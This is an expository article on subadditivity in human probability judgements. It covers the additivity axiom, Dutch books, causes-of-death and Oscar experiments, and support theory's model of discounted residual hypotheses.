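# Subadditivity of probability judgements for exclusive events and the experiments that test it

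## What additivity requires and how a violation is measured

When people estimate the probability of each part of an event, their estimates usually add up to more than the probability that they or others give to the whole event. This pattern is called subadditivity. Probability theory requires the two figures to be equal whenever at most one of the parts can happen. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, list studies going back to 1974 in which both experts and laypeople violated this requirement. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory of judgement around such findings in *Support Theory* (1994).

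In one experiment on causes of death in the United States, participants put the probability of death from cancer at 18%, from heart attack at 22% and from other natural causes at 33%, for a total of 73%. Other participants put the probability of death from natural causes at 58%. The three categories together make up all natural causes, so 73% and 58% are estimates of the same probability, 15 percentage points apart.

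### The additivity rule

Events are mutually exclusive if at most one of them can happen. One roll of a die cannot show both a two and a five, and if every death has a single cause, no death is caused by both cancer and a heart attack. The disjunction of several events is the event that at least one of them happens, which English usually expresses with "or". "Natural causes" is a disjunction even though the phrase has no "or". A partition is a set of exclusive events that covers every possibility. The three natural causes form a partition of all deaths only when "unnatural causes" is added, because some people die in accidents or by violence.

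Psillos and Stergiou (2024), in *Probability and Induction*, give the usual three axioms. No probability is negative. The event that some possible outcome or other occurs has probability 1. And for exclusive events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

This last axiom is additivity. Applying it repeatedly extends it to any finite number of exclusive events. Since the members of a partition are exclusive and cover everything that can happen, their probabilities must sum to 1.

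A count of deaths shows why the rule is plausible. Suppose that out of 1,000 deaths, 180 are from cancer, 220 from heart attacks and 330 from other natural causes. Each death belongs to only one category, so 730 people died of natural causes. If 50 people belonged to both the cancer and heart-attack categories, 180 + 220 would count them twice, and the two categories together would contain only 350 people. A sum of estimates that exceeds the estimate for the whole is therefore a mistake only if the events are mutually exclusive. A participant who took the question to mean "had cancer at the time of death" could give overlapping estimates without breaking the rule. This is one reason to prefer outcomes that plainly cannot coincide, such as different candidates winning the same election.

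Additivity constrains only how a person's probability judgements relate to one another. Someone who answers 5%, 5% and 10% for the three natural causes and 20% for natural causes as a whole satisfies additivity, even though these estimates are far from the true rates. Likewise, the gap between 73% and 58% does not show which figure is closer to the truth, and both could be far off.

### The direction of the violation

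Judgements are subadditive when the probability given to the whole event is less than the sum of the probabilities given separately to its parts, and superadditive when it is greater. The causes-of-death figures are subadditive, but they would have been superadditive if the second group had answered 80% for natural causes. The prefix describes the whole, not the sum, so in subadditive judgements the parts add up to more than the whole.

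Experiments usually find subadditivity, meaning that the judged probabilities of the parts sum to more than the judged probability of the whole. Two formal rivals of probability theory, Shafer's theory of belief functions and Cohen's "Baconian" probabilities, do not fit this finding. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) points out that both drop the additivity rule in favour of superadditive judgements, in which the parts sum to less than the whole.

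### Three comparisons that share a name

Researchers apply the word "subadditivity" to three different comparisons, and a result on one of them does not settle the others.

One test of additivity compares the sum of separate judgements of the parts with a judgement of the whole, as with 73% and 58%. The 73% combines three judgements, whereas the 58% is a single judgement. The wording also differs, because the questions behind the 73% mention cancer and heart attacks and the question about "natural causes" mentions neither.

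A violation can be measured by comparing probability judgements for a packed and an unpacked description of the same event. A packed description names a category without listing its members ("natural causes"), while an unpacked description lists them ("cancer, heart attack or some other natural cause"). Each description gets a single judgement, so no judgements are summed. Under probability theory, the two judgements should be equal because the event is the same. In *Generating Support*, Eva and Brooks (1999) describe the typical departure, in which people give a higher probability to death from natural causes when the question also mentions heart disease, pneumonia or lung cancer.

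The two comparisons are easy to run together because the second is a component of the first. Brenner and Koehler separate them with a chain of inequalities. Writing s for support, meaning the strength of evidence a judge sees for a described hypothesis, and A for a packed description of the same event as "A₁ or A₂", they have

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The left-hand step, "implicit subadditivity", means that the packed description gets no more support than the unpacked one. The right-hand step, "explicit subadditivity", means that the unpacked description, assessed as one question, gets no more support than the combined support for its parts when people assess them one at a time.

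The 15-point gap between 73% and 58% could come from the wording of the category, from asking three questions instead of one, or from both. Separating the two contributions requires another group in the causes-of-death experiment, asked for the probability of death from "cancer, heart attack or some other natural cause". If that group answered 63% (an invented number), wording would account for 5 points and the separate questions for the other 10. If it answered 73%, wording would account for the whole gap, and if it answered 58%, for none of it.

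The distinction matters because the evidence for the two steps is unequal. In *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*, Narens reviews the literature and finds a large and robust effect when separately judged parts are compared with a whole, whether the experimenter describes the whole in packed or unpacked form. Narens considers the evidence much weaker that people judge the packed description less probable than the unpacked one. Citing the 15-point gap as proof that listing examples raises a judged probability therefore relies on the weaker result.

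**Comparing the total over a partition with 1.** The experimenter collects a separate judgement for every member of a partition, but none for the whole, and adds them up. Probability theory requires this total, T, to equal 1, and subadditive judgements make it greater than 1. Brenner and Koehler illustrate this with the five films nominated for a Best Picture Oscar, exactly one of which will win. In each judgement, one film is the focal hypothesis, the possibility whose probability the judge has to state, and the other four make up the residual, "some other film". Each film is focal in one question and part of the residual in the other four.

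This comparison has the advantage of a fixed standard, since the probability that one of the five nominees wins is 1 whatever anybody thinks. In the causes-of-death example, the probability of the whole is also a guess, so an odd answer to one question could produce a gap.

When a partition has only two members, an event and its complement, such as natural and unnatural death, T is the sum of two judgements and is usually about 1. Psychologists call this binary complementarity. In Eva and Brooks's example of a Super Bowl between Denver and Atlanta, one person's probability that Denver wins and another's that Atlanta wins should add up to roughly 1.

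This near-agreement rules out the explanation that totals are large because people inflate whatever possibility a question asks about. If they did, they would inflate Denver when asked about Denver and Atlanta when asked about Atlanta, and the two judgements would sum to more than 1. Brenner and Koehler conclude that the surplus arises from lumping several alternatives together in the residual, though they also refer readers to three papers that challenge the two-member finding.

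Binary complementarity also ties the total to the comparison of parts with a whole. Take a partition into A, B and C. If judgements of C and of "not C" sum to 1, then P(C) = 1 − P(not C). "Not C" is the same event as "A or B". Substituting gives

T = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = 1 + [P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B)].

The expression in brackets is the amount by which the judgements of A and B together exceed the judgement of "A or B". So T exceeds 1 exactly when the judgements of A and B are subadditive, and by the same amount. In the causes-of-death example, a person who gives natural causes 58% and respects complementarity must give unnatural causes 42%. Adding the 73% for the three natural causes yields T = 1.15, and the extra 0.15 is the 15-point difference between 73% and 58%. The derivation assumes that people give the same probability to "not C" and "A or B", which describe the same event. The packed-against-unpacked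 comparison tests this assumption.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure of a violation is the excess, which is the sum of the probabilities judged for the parts minus the probability judged for the whole. For the causes of death it is 73 − 58 = 15 percentage points. The excess is positive for subadditive judgements, negative for superadditive ones and zero for additive ones.

Another measure is the ratio of the sum to the judged whole, here 73/58, or about 1.26. Additive judgements give a ratio of 1. The two measures can rank the same results differently. If people gave a rare category 5% and its parts a total of 20%, the excess would again be 15 points, but the ratio would be 4. The ratio exaggerates small disagreements about unlikely events and is undefined when the judged whole is zero. The excess can be the same for a fourfold disagreement about a rare disease as for a moderate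 one about a common cause of death.

For a full partition, the whole has probability 1, so T equals the ratio and T − 1 equals the excess. But T also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the possibilities, because each further split can add its own excess. A T of 1.5 over four outcomes therefore does not indicate the same tendency in the judges as a T of 1.5 over twelve.

The choice of average also affects the measured total, especially when different people judge different events. If each person's judgements sum to 1, the means will too, but the medians may not. Suppose three people each assign probability 1 to a different one of three outcomes and 0 to the other two. The mean judgement for each outcome is one third, so the means sum to 1, but the median for each is 0, so the medians sum to 0. Some well-known results, including a survey of American lawyers that Narens reproduces,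 are available only as medians, and small deviations from 1 in such data are weak evidence against additivity. Means can also mislead, because the average excess can be zero even when some individuals' totals are far above 1 and others' are far below.

### What a violation can cost

A gap between two estimates may look like a bookkeeping matter. The standard argument that it is more than that turns probabilities into prices. Let a ticket pay $100 if a death chosen at random next year has a stated cause. Someone who puts cancer at 18% should regard $18 as a fair price for the cancer ticket, whether buying or selling. Now give one person all four figures from the example. This person buys tickets on cancer, heart attack and other natural causes for $18 + $22 + $33 = $73, and sells a ticket on natural causes for $58. The net outlay is $15, and no later event brings it back:

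| Cause of the death | Received on the three tickets | Paid out on the ticket sold | Net cost of the tickets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | $100 | $100 | $15 | −$15 |
| Heart attack | $100 | $100 | $15 | −$15 |
| Other natural cause | $100 | $100 | $15 | −$15 |
| Unnatural cause | $0 | $0 | $15 | −$15 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows that, in general, the certain loss equals the excess multiplied by the stake. Each bet has an expected value of zero by the person's own estimates, and the loss comes only from combining them. If the prices are superadditive, the bookmaker can still guarantee a profit by reversing every bet, buying the parts and selling the whole. A Dutch book is also possible with a two-member partition. In another example in the encyclopedia, a person who believes a statement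 to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51 pays $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

The argument has limits, because people can decline to bet and may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. The bookmaker might also get the direction wrong and give them a guaranteed gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this possibility to build a mirror-image "Czech Book" argument for violating the axioms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the problem with non-additive prices can only be that they leave a person open to guaranteed losses in a way that additive prices do not, since those losses may never happen. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, saw the fault as a kind of inconsistency, and that reading fits the experiments best. The three tickets together pay the same as the natural-causes ticket in every row of the table,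 so a person who values the three at $73 in total and the natural-causes ticket at $58 has priced the same payoff differently.

No participant in the causes-of-death experiment gave both the separate figures and the 58%, so a bookmaker could not have made this trade with any one of them. A bookmaker dealing at those prices could still have collected the $15 by selling the three tickets to people in one group and buying the natural-causes ticket from people in the other.

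## Experiments comparing a category with its separately judged parts

The figures of 73% and 58% for natural causes come from Tversky and Koehler's causes-of-death experiment in *Support Theory*. The comparison is fair because one of the three parts is "other natural causes", so together the parts cover the whole category. Without it, they would omit pneumonia, diabetes and many other natural causes, and their sum should be lower than the figure for the category.

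"Other natural causes" also got the highest estimate of the parts, 33%, although it is itself a packed description. If the experimenters had split it further, the sum would probably have risen, because the gap tends to grow with the number of parts. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, describes this pattern as reliable, and *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) also notes it. The 15-point gap is therefore the result for one particular division of natural causes.

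### Probability questions and frequency questions

Tversky and Koehler compared probability questions with frequency questions. A probability question is about a single case, for example "How likely is it that a person who died last year died of cancer?" A frequency question is about a population, for example "What percentage of last year's deaths did cancer cause?" If the person in the first question was chosen at random from those who died last year, the two questions have the same correct answer, and additivity applies equally to both.

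People's answers were subadditive for both probabilities and frequencies, but *Support Theory* reports a larger effect for probabilities. A plausible reason is that a frequency question presents the deaths as a fixed total to be divided among causes. Someone who has assigned 40% of the deaths to cancer and heart attacks can see that only 60% remain for everything else. A question about one unnamed person doesn't make this limit obvious, and each cause can seem fairly likely when considered alone.

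If that is the reason, frequency questions should help most when people think of the total while they answer, which they may not do when the instances are scattered through their own memories. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* (1999) found that people's estimates of how often things had happened to them could also be subadditive, even when the listed parts covered only some of the whole.

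An invented example shows why that last result is striking. Suppose one group reports eating in restaurants 8 times last month, while another reports 5 meals in Italian restaurants and 6 in Chinese ones. The parts add up to 11, even though they leave out every other kind of restaurant. The sum for an incomplete list should be below the whole, so a sum above it is a worse error than the same excess would be for a complete list. A confusing catch-all such as "other natural causes" cannot explain the excess either, because an incomplete list does not need one.

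This is a practical problem for anyone who runs surveys. A questionnaire that asks how many restaurant meals people ate in a month can produce quite a different total from one that asks about each cuisine separately, and the choice between them is often arbitrary.

### Adding a group that judges the list as one question

The causes-of-death gap could come from how the questions were worded or how many were asked. Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky separated these influences in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (1997) by comparing judgements of the category as a whole (packed), of its parts listed in a single question (unpacked), and of each part separately.

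Koehler and colleagues illustrate the scheme with homicide. One question concerns death by "homicide", another concerns death by "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", and two further questions take acquaintances and strangers one at a time. The total gap then splits exactly:

sum of parts − packed = (unpacked − packed) + (sum of parts − unpacked).

The first bracket is implicit subadditivity, the effect of listing the parts, and the second is explicit subadditivity, the effect of asking about each part separately. Rottenstreich and Tversky found both. Tversky and Koehler's original version of the theory had allowed only for the effect of listing, so the finding mattered for the theory as well as for the measurement.

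Brenner and Koehler explain unpacking with the hypothesis that "Joe will fly to Miami this year", which they expand into flying there for business or flying there for pleasure. This example works well for comparing the packed and unpacked descriptions, but less well for comparing the unpacked description with its separately judged parts. Joe could fly to Miami twice in one year, once for each reason, so the two events are not mutually exclusive and the additivity rule does not apply to them. Homicide is a safer example, since a person dies only once and the killer is normally either an acquaintance or a stranger.

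The experimenter also has to keep the rest of the question unchanged. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking the focal hypothesis raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it. If a question lists the natural causes and also replaces "unnatural causes" with "accident, homicide, suicide or some other unnatural cause", the two effects could cancel, and the experimenter would then wrongly conclude that listing the natural causes had no effect.

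Brenner and Koehler offer two possible explanations for why a list raises an estimate. The list may remind the judge of something overlooked, as when a person who thinks of Joe only as a businessman forgets that he takes holidays. Or it may give more weight to something the judge already knew. Hardly anyone forgets that cancer kills people, so added weight seems the likelier explanation for causes of death, at least for the diseases that the question names.

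Rottenstreich and Tversky attributed the effect of separate questions to two other processes. In *repacking*, a person reads the list and merges its members back into the original category. Someone asked about "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" may reasonably treat this as a question about homicide. In *anchoring*, the person starts from an estimate for one member of the list and adjusts it upwards for the others, but not by enough.

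The two processes affect the results differently. In the following invented figures, people assign 12% to homicide by an acquaintance, 13% to homicide by a stranger and 18% to homicide as a packed category. The separate parts therefore always sum to 25%, a total gap of 7 points over the packed category.

| How people treat the unpacked list | Judgement of the list | Implicit step | Explicit step |
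|---|---|---|---|
| They assess both members fully and add them | 25% | 7 points | 0 points |
| They repack it into "homicide" | 18% | 0 points | 7 points |
| They start at 12% and adjust to 16% | 16% | −2 points | 9 points |

If people repack the list completely, they judge it as they would the packed category, so the whole gap appears in the explicit step. Anchoring can even push the judgement of the list below that of the packed category. Both processes therefore enlarge the explicit step and shrink the implicit one, which fits Narens's conclusion that the evidence for the explicit step is much stronger. A small or missing implicit effect does not show that people neglected nothing when they judged the packed category, because they may have neglected some kinds of homicide then and repacked the list when they judged it.

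Some experiments find that breaking up an event lowers its estimated probability. Wisniewski and co-authors found this when the list named an unrepresentative instance, and *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024) found it when an outcome's chance was given as several separate probabilities.

### The objection that the question is a hint

Participants might reasonably treat the question itself as evidence. Experimenters presumably have some reason to ask about heart attacks rather than lightning, so a participant who is unsure of the figures could take the question as a sign that heart attacks are common. The higher estimates for the parts would then reflect a sensible inference, and any error would lie in trusting the experimenter. The category question also gives participants a hint, but the group that judges the parts receives several hints, and their effects add up.

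Tversky and Koehler replied with a study in which the focal possibility was set by the last digit of each participant's telephone number rather than by the experimenter. Participants estimated the percentage of couples who had that many children, so someone whose number ended in 4 estimated the percentage with four children. Participants knew where the digit came from and that it carried no information about families.

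The estimated percentages of couples with each number of children from 0 to 9 summed to more than 100%. The correct total is slightly under 100%, because some couples have ten or more children. The estimates exceeded 100% even though the question asked about frequencies, the form in which Tversky and Koehler found the weaker effect.

This shows that the hint is not a complete explanation. The digit could still have influenced the estimates in some way, but a pull towards it would not explain a total above 100%. People sometimes drift towards a number they have just seen, so a participant with a 9 might give an answer closer to 9%. But the digits from 0 to 9 sum to only 45, so if the estimates would otherwise have summed to 100%, this pull would have reduced the total.

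A more serious rival explanation is *partition dependence*, in which the way a question divides the possibilities affects how probable people judge them to be. Someone who knows nothing about mortality might give every category in the question an equal share. This person would give natural causes 50% if asked to divide deaths between natural and unnatural causes. If the categories were cancer, heart attack, other natural causes and unnatural causes, the same person would give each 25%, so natural causes would total 75%. Participants do know something about death, but even a partial lean towards equal shares would produce a gap in the observed direction. The telephone study does not exclude this explanation, because a person who sees only "four children" and "some other number" might lean towards one half, whatever the source of the 4.

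*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) is a preregistered replication of work on partition dependence that Craig Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. It used an online sample of 603 Americans and was a Registered Report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected the data. The study is relevant to a possible cause of the causes-of-death gap, but it does not repeat that experiment or the comparison of packed, unpacked and separate judgements.

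### Different people or the same person

In the telephone study, each participant judged only one digit, so no individual answer could break the additivity rule. A person who said that 30% of couples have two children might have given coherent percentages if asked about every number.

The total is still informative, because averaging coherent beliefs cannot push it above 100%. Suppose every participant had a fixed, coherent set of percentages, one for each number of children, and reported the one they were asked about. Each person's percentages would sum to at most 100% over the ten digits, and so would the averages across all participants. Since the last digit of a telephone number is close to a random draw, people whose number ends in 4 should have much the same beliefs as people whose number ends in 7, so the average answers of the ten groups should also sum to roughly 100% or less. A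 total well above 100% therefore means that many people's percentages are incoherent, or that people have no fixed percentages and their answers depend on which question they are asked. Comparisons between groups cannot distinguish these two explanations.

The same reasoning applies to the causes of death, as long as the groups start with similar beliefs. Random assignment makes that likely in a large sample, but in a small one, a few people in one group who are pessimistic about cancer could account for several percentage points of the difference between the groups.

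Asking each person to judge both the category and its parts avoids the problem of unlike groups and can show that an individual's own judgements conflict. It also lets people notice the conflict and remove it. Someone who has just written 18%, 22% and 33% can add them up before answering the question about natural causes, and many people would feel obliged to make the figures agree. A small gap may therefore reflect this arithmetic, and is a poor guide to how the person would have answered one question alone. A large gap is stronger evidence of subadditivity because it appears even though people had the chance to reconcile their answers.

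*Medicine in words and numbers* (2007) found such gaps in judgements of medical diagnoses. Participants read short descriptions of patients and judged the probability of every diagnosis on a list. The diagnoses formed a partition, so each person's figures for a patient should have summed to 100%. Some participants received a short list with two named diagnoses and a packed option for all others, while the rest received a long list that unpacked that option.

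Participants judged several diagnoses for each of three patients, and their judgements were subadditive for all three. This held for both lists and whether people answered on a scale of words, numbers or both. For every patient, the excess over 100% was significantly larger with the long list. Each person judged the whole set of possibilities, so the excess is hard to attribute to differences between groups.

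The comparison between the two lists, however, uses judgements from different people. It also combines the two effects that Rottenstreich and Tversky separated. The long list named additional diagnoses and asked for a separate judgement of each, so either change could have caused the increase.

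## Support theory: judging descriptions rather than events

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler explain subadditive judgements by attaching judged probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. They call these descriptions hypotheses. In probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, so every correct description of that event must get the same number. Brenner and Koehler give the example of an election in which the incumbent is a Democrat. "The Democratic candidate wins" and "the incumbent candidate wins" describe the same outcome, yet a voter may find one more believable than the other. Psychologists call such judgements *nonextensional* because they differ between descriptions that have the same extension, meaning the same set of outcomes.

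The theory aims to predict what people will answer, without claiming that they should answer that way. Narens (2003) therefore classes it as a descriptive theory of how people evaluate uncertain propositions, unlike normative theories of evidence such as Shafer's.

### From support to a judged probability

According to Koehler and colleagues, the support s(A) that a judge sees for a hypothesis A can come from data, such as the homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely Jim's personality matches the stereotype of an engineering student. When a judge has to say how likely A is rather than B, and exactly one of them is true, the judged probability is A's share of their combined support:

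P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

If A has support 4 and B has support 3, the judged probability of A is 4/7, or about 0.571. Supports of 40 and 30 would give the same probability, so the unit of support is arbitrary.

This formula and the inequalities for packed and unpacked descriptions, s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂), together imply the effects of unpacking. Suppose the focal hypothesis has support 4, the packed alternative "something else" has support 3, and a list of the alternative's members has support 4. Suppose also that the members' supports add up to 6 when the judge assesses them one at a time. The judged probability of the focal hypothesis is then 4/7 = 0.571 against the packed alternative and 4/8 = 0.5 against the list. It would be 4/10 = 0.4 if every member kept its full separate support. Unpacking the focal hypothesis raises its judged probability, because it increases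 the numerator.

The function s takes one hypothesis at a time, so the notation also implies that the support for B is the same whatever alternative B is compared with. Brenner and Koehler call this assumption context independence.

### Two outcomes, and more than two

For two hypotheses, exchanging the focal one and the alternative gives

P(A, B) + P(B, A) = s(A)/[s(A) + s(B)] + s(B)/[s(A) + s(B)] = 1.

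The two judged probabilities add up to 1 whatever the supports are, even if one hypothesis is a packed description, because both judgements use the same two support values. This is how the theory accounts for binary complementarity, although Idson, Krantz and colleagues report two-way sums both above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

A sum of 1 may also be weaker evidence about people's beliefs than it seems. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (2023) argues that people using a numerical scale are in effect dividing 100 points between two hypotheses. This draws their attention to the alternative and makes them more likely to give both sides' evidence equal weight. On this view, people who express their certainty in some other way might neglect the alternative, and the sum of 1 would partly be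 a product of the response scale.

With three or more outcomes, the judge compares each one with its residual. Write "not A" for the residual of A, and S for the sum of all the outcomes' separate supports. The chain of inequalities limits the support for "not A" to at most S − s(A), so the denominator in the formula is at most S. Therefore

P(A, not A) ≥ s(A)/S.

The same holds for every other outcome. The right-hand sides add up to S/S = 1, so T is at least 1, and it exceeds 1 if packing reduces the support of any residual. With a partition of two, T equals 1 because each residual has only one member, so there is nothing to pack together.

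Suppose four outcomes, A, B, C and D, have supports 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each residual has half the total support of its parts. The supports of B, C and D add up to 6, so the residual for A has support 3.

| Outcome | Support | Support for the residual | Judged probability | Share of total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 0.571 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 3.5 | 0.462 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.2 |
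| D | 1 | 4.5 | 0.182 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10 | | 1.55 | 1 |

The discount raises every judgement above the outcome's share of the total support. The strongest outcome gains the most percentage points (17, compared with 8 for D, the weakest), but D gains the most relative to its share.

### How much support the residual loses

The one-half in this example is a residual weight, w, defined for the residual of A by

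s(not A) = w × [s(B) + s(C) + s(D)].

A weight of 1 means that packing loses no support, so the judgements are additive. A lower weight gives a larger T, but T also depends on the number of outcomes. If n outcomes have equal support and every residual has the same weight w, then T = n/[1 + w(n − 1)]. With w = 0.5, T is 1.6 for four outcomes and 1.85 for twelve, and it approaches 2 as n increases.

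A constant weight has a consequence that turns out to be wrong. If new evidence doubles every support in the table, to 8, 6, 4 and 2, the numerators and denominators all double and no judgement changes. Koehler and colleagues proposed instead that the weight falls as the support for the focal hypothesis rises:

w = 1 − βs(A), with β greater than 0.

They call this the linear discounting model. The idea is that a judge with strong evidence for A has little reason to consider the alternatives one by one, and so overlooks much of the evidence for them. If the evidence for A is weak, the judge is more likely to ask what else could be true.

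With β = 0.1 and the original supports, the weights are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the total T is 1.25. Doubling the supports lowers the weights to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and raises T to 1.70. So evidence that favours every hypothesis should increase the total, as it did in experiments with college majors and crime stories. In probability theory the total cannot rise, because one outcome can become more probable only if others become less so.

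The rule cannot hold without limit. With β = 0.1, any support above 10 would give a negative weight.

To test the rule, Koehler and colleagues needed a measure of support that did not come from the probability judgements. In their first experiment, 46 students rated from 0 to 10 how closely pairs of academic fields were related. Another 115 people judged the probability that a student who had taken a certain course majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Treating relatedness as support, the researchers fitted a single value, β = 0.107, to sixteen average judgements. The resulting predictions correlated 0.94 with the judgements, compared with 0.62 for predictions that used a constant weight.

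Despite its high correlation with the judgements, the linear rule can make large errors at the extremes. Statistics and economics had a relatedness rating of 8.73, which gives a weight of only 0.07 and a predicted probability of 0.87, but the average judgement was 0.66. For the other three majors, given the same statistics course, the rule's predictions were within 0.04 of people's judgements. The crime stories gave weaker evidence for the rule. It again had the higher correlation (0.78 against 0.59), but its average error was larger than that of a constant weight, and β did not differ reliably from zero. The data favour a weight that falls as focal support rises, but they do not establish that the decline is linear.

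### Which members of the residual lose weight

A single weight treats all members of the residual alike. Brenner and Koehler gave each member its own:

s(not A) = w(B, not A) × s(B) + w(C, not A) × s(C) + w(D, not A) × s(D).

They call w(B, not A) the local weight of B in "not A", and they call the residual weight of the previous model the global weight. The global weight is an average of the local weights in which stronger members count for more.

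The finer division removes an ambiguity because it lets us compare the weight of the same member in two different residuals. Global weights can differ between residuals even when the strength of the focal outcome has no influence. If judges always gave A, B and C local weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, whichever outcome was focal, the global weight would be lower for "not A", whose members have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, than for "not C", whose members have weights of 0.8 and 0.6.

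The first experiment used the five nominees for the 1998 Best Picture Oscar. A control group at the University of Waterloo divided 100% among all five films at once, which treated the films equally and so gave estimates of their supports. The other participants first judged only the probability that one target film would win. They then rated that film on several qualities, a task meant to stop them from mentally dividing the 100% among the films. On the next page, they divided the remaining percentage among the other four films.

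To find a local weight, the researchers divided the odds of the member against the target in the target group by the same odds in the control group:

w(B, not A) = [P_A(B)/P_A(A)] / [P(B)/P(A)],

where P_A is the average judgement when A was the target and P is the control group's average. *Titanic* got 56.0% from the control group and 76.9% as the target. *As Good As It Gets* got 12.3% from the control group and 6.0% from the people who had started with *Titanic*. Its weight in "not *Titanic*" is therefore (6.0/76.9)/(12.3/56.0), or about 0.36. People gave it roughly a third of the support, relative to *Titanic*, that it had when they considered all the films together.

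Each person's five figures had to add up to 100%, so nobody's final answers were subadditive. The excess appears only when T sums the judgements that five different groups gave to their target films.

The second experiment repeated the Best Picture task at UCLA and added the Best Actor award. For the third, the researchers recruited basketball fans online and asked them which of four teams would win the 1998 college championship. They analysed the fans who favoured North Carolina separately from those who favoured Kentucky. In the fourth, students judged frequencies by dividing 1,000 social science students among four majors.

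| Judgement | People analysed | T | Local weights below 1 | Lower weights when the focal hypothesis was stronger | Lower weights for stronger members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Picture, Waterloo | 186 | 135% | 80% | 90% of tests | 87% of tests |
| Best Picture, UCLA | 202 | 139% | 100% | 87% | 43% |
| Best Actor, UCLA | 202 | 129% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Basketball, North Carolina fans | 59 | 132% | 92% | 75% | 58% |
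| Basketball, Kentucky fans | 55 | 129% | 83% | 83% | 42% |
| College majors | 181 | 137% | 100% | 42% | 83% |

People discounted nearly every member of the residual. This is a stronger result than T above 1, which could occur if people neglected two films and gave the other two full weight. Most exceptions were slight. The largest, a weight of 2.25 for Utah in "not Stanford", came from the Kentucky fans, who averaged only eleven per condition.

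The strength of the focal hypothesis also mattered in most of the data. In the Waterloo group, the weights in "not *Titanic*" ran from 0.35 to 0.47, while those in "not *The Full Monty*", the residual of the weakest film, ran from 0.70 to 1.05. *Titanic*'s large lead over its rivals could have produced this pattern alone, but judgements of the Best Actor nominees, who were much closer together, showed it too. The percentages are still less reliable than they look, because the 30 tests in the Waterloo data come from only ten pairs of films, and all the weights in one residual depend on the same judgement of the target. If a group overrated its target film, all four weights would fall together.

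The college majors did not fit the pattern, with only 42% of tests in the predicted direction, slightly below chance. The researchers also fitted a linear formula, w(B, not A) = 1 − αs(B) − βs(A), and found β above zero in all six data sets, including the majors. This does not make up for the failed prediction with the majors, because the formula has no separate constant for general discounting and can bring weights below 1 only through α or β. β may be positive simply because all twelve weights were below 1, and a model with one constant weight fitted the majors slightly better.

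It remains unclear whether strong members of the residual lose more than weak ones. They did for the Waterloo students and the college majors, but the other four data sets were close to evenly split.

The table leaves out people whose figures did not add up to 100%. At Waterloo, 54 people were left out for this reason, nearly all from the target groups, so the target and control groups may have contained different kinds of people. The basketball website accepted only totals of 100%, so such people stayed in the sample, and T was still about 130%.

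### Why packing costs support

According to Koehler and colleagues, the residual may lose support because the judge forgets some of the possibilities it contains, or gives little weight to those that the question does not make salient. Listing possibilities raises an estimate by countering the same two effects.

Forgetting is a poor explanation for the Oscar results, because the instructions listed all five films. Forgetting should matter more when the alternatives are not listed, as when a mechanic judges whether a car has "some other fault". Listing the alternatives in the question itself reduces the discount but does not eliminate it. In one experiment with college majors, the estimate of β was 0.096 when the alternative was "another social science" and 0.077 when the question listed the other three.

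Both causes fit a broader account in which people merge the alternatives into a single impression and then judge how well the evidence fits it. Koehler and colleagues illustrate what is lost with a burglary in which the burglar had a key to the building. Every suspect is an employee, so the key points to each of them. If there are four suspects, the key should support "one of the other three" three times as much as it supports the focal suspect. Someone who has reduced the others to "some other employee" may count it once on each side. Details that belong to only one of the alternatives tend to drop out. If most of the other suspects are men, "male" may become part of the merged impression, but one suspect's left-handedness probably won't.

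A merged impression could also reduce differences within the residual. Brenner and Koehler imagine someone judging whether the crime film *L.A. Confidential* will win Best Picture, who reflects that gritty crime films seldom do. That thought favours every rival about equally and may distract the judge from the particular appeal of *Titanic*. Strong alternatives would then lose more support than weak ones, because there was more evidence in their favour to overlook.

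The local weights do not measure these processes directly, because people judge the target against everything else before they are asked to consider the other films individually. Someone who never thought of *The Full Monty* during the first judgement could still give it several per cent in the second.

### Testable claims and fitted quantities

Several of the theory's predictions can be tested without measuring support. Two-way judgements must sum to 1, T must not fall below 1, and unpacking a hypothesis must not lower its judged probability. If any of these predictions reliably failed, that would count against the theory as it stands.

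Context independence also has a testable consequence. Dividing P(A, B) by P(B, A) gives s(A)/s(B), the judged odds of A over B. The odds of A over B and of B over C therefore determine the odds of A over C, which must equal their product. If A, B and C have supports 4, 3 and 2, the product is 4/3 × 3/2 = 2, so a judge should give A a probability of two thirds against C.

*Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments* tested the assumption by asking people how likely a cyclist was to win a simulated race, and found systematic violations. When two riders were similar on one characteristic, participants gave more weight to the riders' differences on the others. The support for a rider therefore depends on the opponent, and no single number s(A) can represent it. Brenner and Koehler cite several studies in which the assumption held, so it may hold for some comparisons and fail when people can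 readily match the hypotheses' features against each other.

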